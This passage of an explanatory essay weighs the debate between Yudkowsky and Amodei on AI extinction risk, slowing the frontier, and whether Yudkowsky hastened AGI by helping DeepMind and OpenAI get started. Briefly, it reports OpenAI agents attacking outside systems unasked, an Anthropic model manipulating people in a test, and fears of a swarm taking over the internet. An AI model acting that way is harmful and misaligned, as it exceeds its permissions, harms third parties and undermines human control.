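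Further on, he argued that the theory behind the pessimism contains a hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found that real models are much more complicated and take on a range of humanlike motives from the human writing they are trained on.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never assumed this. He and others discuss a superintelligence that wants one thing, such as paperclips, because a single goal is easier to explain. An AI that wanted a hundred things would be just as deadly if none of them required living people, since it would still want all the matter and energy it could get. His colleagues at MIRI made the same complaint, and one added that Amodei hadn't named his opponents, which made it hard for readers to check what they say.

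Yudkowsky is right that his argument doesn't depend on how many goals an AI has. But Amodei's evidence is still relevant to it, because it matters which goals the AI has. If training on human writing gives models some real concern for people, a hundred humanlike motives are much better than a hundred random ones. Yudkowsky has to show that this concern is shallow, or that it won't survive as the models become smarter than their makers. Experiments on today's models can provide some evidence about whether it is shallow, but much less about whether it will last.

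By September Amodei wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under his plan, each company would let evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

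Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky had asked nearly the same question about public alarm in 2021. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but those of 2026 are a "gold mine", and even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky wants a halt with no end date because he doesn't expect a couple of years to be enough.

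Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reviewed the same events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which marked the book's anniversary. They wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" a nation-state's hacking ability in its Mythos model, and they described the company's programme for helping organisations defend themselves as an attempt to prevent a crisis. Alongside the attacks by OpenAI's agents, they cited an incident in which an Anthropic model had manipulated people during a cybersecurity test. Amodei also says that Anthropic had incidents of this kind, though less severe ones.

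These incidents partly support both sides. A careful company still had the problem, and it was surprised by what its own model could do. But if its failures really were milder, its care made some difference, at least with models that people can still shut down.

In his second essay on pacing, at the end of November, Amodei specified for the first time how long Anthropic would hold back. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei had presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and he also proposed laws that would bind every company.

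The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more substantial objection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would have to end before the work was finished. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. It would have the US resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is close to Yudkowsky's position on timing, but unlike him, the group accepts racing as a last resort.

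### What insiders can confirm

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei called for a slower pace, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which had drawn 169 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

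The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion after six weeks in the job. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the danger of extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but defended Coxon against such attacks, noting that Coxon had earlier spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus's more useful point is that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies commonly think, but his job gave him no special knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone.

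Anthropic's own staff confirm Yudkowsky's claim that people at the companies knowingly run a risk of extinction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's estimate does not support Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, because a risk somewhat above 10% leaves plenty of room for a careful builder to do better than a careless one. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what anyone was supposed to do.

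The companies' calls for restraint confirm that good intentions at the leading labs have not been enough to control the pace. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's view that a lab pausing alone would change which lab leads and achieve little else. That may well be true, but it is awkward for the company's founding argument, in which a careful builder was supposed to be safer partly because it would stop when something looked wrong. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but by the company's own reasoning another lab would then take the lead.

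The calls for restraint also fit the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if the concern is genuine. A coordinated slowdown would let the leader keep its position, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. This motive is a reason to set the limits in law, which Amodei now says he wants too, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

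### Joining without the optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a considered defence of working at Anthropic when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he accepted much of what Yudkowsky says about the companies. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought Anthropic might play a part in that. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

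Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought the work could matter, and that whether a person does good inside an institution is a separate question from whether the institution does good overall. Yudkowsky could object that respected recruits lend the company credibility and make a halt look less urgent. But adding one careful employee to an existing company speeds up the race far less than founding the company did. Carlsmith's reasons can therefore justify taking a job at Anthropic even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody should have started it.

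## Did Yudkowsky himself speed up the race, as Sam Altman said?

Yudkowsky probably did speed up the race by drawing people and money towards AGI, though probably not more than anyone else. Altman made the stronger claim on Twitter on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

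People disagreed about whether this was praise. Smoking Robot's newsletter article *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) treats the post as part of a public quarrel, in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping a cause that Yudkowsky seemed to reject. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) took the Nobel suggestion as real admiration and held it against Yudkowsky, as a sign that the worst people in the world already liked him. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, cited the remark about OpenAI as a reason to take Yudkowsky seriously.

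Altman's remark could have been both praise and a taunt. He runs a company that is trying to build AGI, so he could sincerely thank somebody for speeding it up. But he also knew that Yudkowsky thinks speeding it up brings everyone's death closer.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

The claim about DeepMind has the best evidence. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference, the Singularity Summit, and the investor Peter Thiel paid for it. Thiel had also given early funding to Yudkowsky's institute. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was already familiar with Yudkowsky's circle. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong post prompted partly by Altman's remark, recalled that Legg had joined discussions on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, and had won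 a cash prize from the institute.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares confirm that MIRI introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to their first major funder, Peter Thiel, at a conference it held in 2010. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and knew that he loved chess. Business Insider reports that at a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

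"Helped" is therefore a fair word. Someone who spent a year preparing to meet one investor might well have reached him, or another investor, some other way, but there were few investors to try. Altman told Bloomberg that even in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project, Fortune (2025) reported.

Most of the money came from people who did not share Yudkowsky's fears. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to AI safety work, did invest in DeepMind, but he wrote in a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. In a September 2025 lecture, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's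 *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

### How the argument reached OpenAI's founders

Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI was less direct. In December 2022 he wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. Any part he had in the 2015 decision must have come through his writing and other people.

Nick Bostrom was the most important of them. His *Superintelligence* introduced a much wider audience to arguments that Yudkowsky had been making for years. Yudkowsky says that even the book's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, comes from a misunderstanding of one of his own ideas.

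In *WilliamKiely's Shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong thread that quotes at length from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, WilliamKiely writes that Musk took the danger of AI seriously largely because of Bostrom and the people around him. Mallaby writes that DeepMind arranged a secret meeting of philosophers and technologists in 2015 to give some substance to Google's promise of an AI oversight board. Hassabis hoped to win over potential rivals, so he let Musk host the meeting at Musk's headquarters in Hawthorne, California. After hearing the presentations, Musk founded a rival lab, OpenAI, with Altman.

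Altman had also come across the argument. In a 2015 blog post recalled by the NonZero Newsletter, he worried that a superintelligence able to survive without people might choose to discard them. He also hoped it might help people upload themselves and live forever in computers. OpenAI's leaders were still using the language of AI risk in 2018, when Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Yudkowsky said nearly the same thing on Bankless in 2023, as an argument against companies like OpenAI.

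The founders' emails from 2015 show more fear of Google than of AI itself, but fearing that Google would own AGI required believing that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. Few people in business believed this in 2015, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had done much to spread the idea, so the emails are weaker evidence against Altman's claim than they seem. Altman is a good witness to what moved him, though he was writing more than seven years later about one of his harshest critics. His word "critical" is plausible in the sense that OpenAI's founders needed the idea, but they could probably have got it from someone other than Yudkowsky, since the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had been predicting for decades that computers would overtake people.

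Altman's remaining claim, that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, is easy to believe. The journalist Kevin Roose, who profiled Yudkowsky for The New York Times in 2025, wrote that he routinely met employees of top AI companies who said, somewhat sheepishly, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began this very long work of fan fiction in 2010 to teach people to reason better. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, which reproduces the profile, also includes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's recollection that Yudkowsky, as a teenager, thought AGI was coming soon and that only he was clever enough to create it. Some of the enthusiasm he spread was therefore intentional. He realised only in 2001, after founding his institute, that such an AI would not necessarily be friendly.

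### What would have happened anyway

Attracting people and money to AGI is different from making the technology work. MIRI spent its first two decades holding workshops and trying to work out the mathematics of superhuman minds. The companies built their systems on neural networks, which owe little to that work. Before OpenAI existed, Ilya Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom. When LessWrong users argued about this in 2023, one listed people who would have worked on AI without the site, including Sutskever, Hassabis, and two pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is true only if starting companies did more for AGI than inventing the methods they use.

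Safety researchers did contribute one important method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and others developed it, and it works by having people compare a model's answers and then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. They meant it as a step towards alignment, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that work on this method had caused a huge increase in AI investment. Yudkowsky deserves little credit or blame for that work, except as a founder of the field.

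One argument that any speed-up was small is that video games and other industries would have paid for better chips whether or not anybody was worried about superintelligence. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that starts ten years late gets 32 times as much for its money, and can repeat in months some experiments that took the pioneers years. It would therefore finish less than ten years late, unless progress depends mostly on a long chain of ideas that each need the one before. One participant in the 2023 debate thought that even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI forward by less than four years.

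Other people think this makes technology sound too inevitable. Investors largely neglected solar power for a couple of decades after the 1970s, although the physics was well known. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, Microsoft and Facebook might have improved their translation and advertising and seen no reason to spend a fortune on a general-purpose language model. Somebody had to fund one before there was proof it would work, and people who already believed AGI was possible were more likely to do so.

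Guesses on LessWrong about the total speed-up range from about six months to about five years, and one participant put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at 3%. Nobody has a good way to check these numbers, and the people offering them belong to the community whose importance they are estimating. A few years seems more likely than a decade, because many able people were already working on neural networks and chips were already getting cheaper. Yudkowsky is responsible for only part of any speed-up, since the guesses cover everyone in his circle and some also include effective altruists.

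A later start might also have been more dangerous. If companies had discovered the value of scale only after chips became cheap, their systems could have improved very quickly, and the people in charge might never have heard of alignment. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think he improved the race because the leading laboratories at least discuss alignment. This would not reassure him much, since he doesn't think their concern has brought them closer to solving it.

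### Regret, and whether the warnings backfired

Yudkowsky's closest thing to a reply is a short passage in the 2025 book, where he and Soares write that MIRI had some "downstream effects that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". They mention the introduction to DeepMind's funder, then note Altman's claims about interest in AGI and the founding of OpenAI without accepting or disputing them. The passage is mild compared with Yudkowsky's 2021 posts about the people who launched OpenAI.

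Yudkowsky told Roose that asking him to focus on AI's present harms was like asking Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his time on factory workers poisoned by radium. Szilard is also an apt comparison because his warning about a German atomic bomb helped to start the American bomb project. He was so afraid of a German bomb that he helped to write the letter about it that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. Someone defending Yudkowsky in the *Toxoplasma* discussion cited the same letter, and argued that nobody can blame it for Hiroshima without working out what would have happened if Einstein had never sent it.

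In 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, argued that if OpenAI's launch did as much damage as Yudkowsky claimed, the harm from even a small part in making AI safety popular outweighs any good the effective altruism movement has done. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, had recently passed on the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that bringing about DeepMind and OpenAI was one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI. Berger did not endorse this view, but he said he had seen little attempt to grapple with it.

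A commenter replied that the writer had misread Yudkowsky, who was complaining about what Musk did when OpenAI was created, not about growing attention to the risk. The writer thanked the commenter for the clarification. The commenter is right about what Yudkowsky meant, but the warnings may still have done harm. If Musk founded OpenAI partly out of fear of AI, the people who spread that fear helped cause the launch, even though they wanted him to respond differently.

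Habryka went further in the messages he published in 2023. He thought that talk of alignment had mostly made people more excited about AGI and keener to race towards it, and that people worried about the risk were responsible for a very substantial share of the progress. He was unsure of the details, but he no longer trusted that helping the community grow was good for the world. This was part of the reason his organisation closed a Berkeley office for people working on such risks, where rent alone cost about $70,000 a month.

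It is hard to say what people worried about AI should have done instead. If warnings lead others to build it faster, keeping quiet gains some time, but then nobody prepares for the danger. WilliamKiely came to accept as roughly true the claim that the AI safety community had created OpenAI, partly because Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had welcomed the new company in a 2017 book. He still thought that competitors to DeepMind would have appeared sooner or later, with founders giving some other good reason for starting them. Warnings can add little to the race now, whatever they did in 2010 or 2015, because the profits are obvious to everyone.

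Altman's remark doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's arguments against the labs, because who introduced Hassabis to Thiel has no bearing on whether anyone can align a superintelligence. The remark is a criticism only if hastening AGI was harmful, as Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky can also cite his own history as another example in his case against Anthropic, since people who accepted much of his warning responded by building what he had warned them about.

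It does count against his judgement of how people would react to him, which matters now that he is addressing voters and governments. In the 2010s his ideas reached investors and founders, who could respond to the prospect of an immensely powerful machine by trying to own one. Voters and governments can forbid building one, but governments can also build AI themselves, and in 2021 he worried that alarmed officials would try to build it first.
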